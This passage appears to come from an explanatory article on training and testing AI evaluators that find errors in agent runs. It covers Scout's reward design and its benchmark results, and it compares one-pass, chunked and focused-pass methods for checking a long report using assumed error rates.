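The training data began with 2,416 software and computer-use runs, with each step labelled correct or incorrect. Rahman and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and asked it to explain them step by step. They discarded any explanation whose verdicts didn't match the labels and tried again. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 of the runs. It then trained on the same runs with reinforcement learning, writing its own analyses and receiving rewards for correct verdicts.

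Choosing the reward was difficult because only about 9% of the steps were wrong. A model would almost never receive a reward for judging every step of a long run correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right about 95% of steps would be right about every step in 21% of 30-step runs and 0.6% of 100-step runs.

Another option was to average two detection rates: the share of wrong steps the model catches, Rᵢ, and the share of correct steps it recognises as correct, R꜀. But a model that calls every step correct has Rᵢ = 0 and R꜀ = 1, so it would earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

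| Behaviour on a failed run | Rᵢ | R꜀ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches 60% of wrong steps, recognises 80% of correct ones | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The product makes up 70% of the reward on failed runs. The other 30% depends on whether Scout correctly identifies the run as containing a mistake, so Scout has something to learn from before it can find the right steps. On runs without mistakes, Scout earns the 70% only if it marks every step as correct. A single false alarm therefore loses the full 70% whether the run has 10 steps or 200, and Scout has more chances to make one on a longer run.

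Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs outside its training data, 133 of which had failed. They report that it located first mistakes more accurately than much larger frontier models did, and that this skill carried over to science runs, although Scout had trained only on software and computer use.

They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent at the same task. The table shows how often the chosen attempt succeeded.

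| Who chose the attempt | Terminal tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Nobody (one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |

Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the terminal tasks is about five tasks out of only 89, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash on the software tasks is three out of 500. Scout probably did best on terminal tasks because they made up about three-quarters of the labelled runs. The evaluator also doesn't have to find the mistake to choose an attempt, only tell a good attempt from a bad one. These results therefore show that Scout is useful, but they are not direct evidence that it finds errors in long runs.

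### A 40-page report, checked three ways

Suppose an AI evaluator has to check a 40-page report of about 27,000 tokens. The report contains 20 local errors, each visible within two pages, and four errors that require a view of the whole report: two contradictions and two omissions. The evaluator could check it in any of three ways:

- **One pass:** the model reads the whole report and lists every error.
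- **Isolated chunks:** the model checks 20 two-page chunks in separate calls and never sees the other pages.
- **Focused passes:** the model sees the whole report in each of 20 calls but checks only two pages at a time. One more call looks only for contradictions and omissions.

All the rates in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how the methods compare. No study has measured them for a report like this.

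| Assumed rates | One pass | Isolated chunks | Focused passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local errors found | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Contradictions and omissions found | 25% | 0% | 50%, all in the final call |
| False alarms per call | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2, plus 1 in the final call |

The isolated chunks have slightly more false alarms per call than the focused passes because the model may object to a term that the report defines on another page. With these rates, the expected results are:

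| Expected result | One pass | Isolated chunks | Focused passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Tokens of report read | 27,000 | 27,000 | 567,000 |
| Local errors missed | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Contradictions and omissions missed | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| All errors missed, out of 24 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| False alarms | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Both ways of splitting the work roughly halve the number of missed errors but produce more false alarms. A person can probably dismiss five or six false alarms quickly, but if any flagged error blocks publication, almost every report will be blocked, as the false-alarm formula predicts.

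Focused passes look expensive for one fewer miss. If caching cut the price of rereading stored text to a tenth of normal, the 21 calls would cost about as much as three full readings. Adding the final call to the isolated chunks would be cheaper still, and would reduce misses to six with only 54,000 tokens of reading, though false alarms would rise to seven. Under these assumptions, the final call is the best value. Focused passes become more attractive if the pages depend heavily on one another, because a model that sees only two of them will then miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

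A much better model could do better in one pass. If it found 95% of local errors and 75% of the others that way, it would miss only two errors. Reading the chunks in isolation, it would still miss at least four, however well it read each one.

Some current models may be that good on certain documents. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often AI verifiers find known errors in economics papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models, some 18 months earlier, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% when each paper had one error.

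Models were worse at detecting errors when a paper contained more than one, although the tests with two errors did not include all the newest models. If a model can find a single error in a whole paper but misses some when there are two, the paper's length is probably not the main problem. The model may be stopping its search too early, and asking separate questions about each part should help prevent that.

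### Choosing a method

Evaluating chunks in isolation suits work whose parts don't depend on each other, such as a batch of unrelated translations. It is also the only choice if the work doesn't fit in the context window. Summaries of the other parts can then supply some of the missing context, as in DeFA.

For a report, a contract or a program, it is safer to give the evaluator the whole text and ask about one part at a time, then ask separately about contradictions and omissions. Someone with a strong model should first plant several errors in one document and see how many the model finds in a single pass, because splitting the work may not be worth it. A test with only one error could make the model look better than it is.

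Training a specialist makes sense for an organisation that checks a lot of similar work and has reliable labels. Labelling can take a lot of expert time. The tests of DRIFT drew on 2,790 research runs, for which seven experts each spent more than 300 hours reading runs and correcting labels. Domhan and Zhu avoided this work by reusing existing annotations. A specialist also needs regular tests on new work, because newer agents may make different mistakes from the ones it was trained on. Scout's training runs, for example, came from agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.
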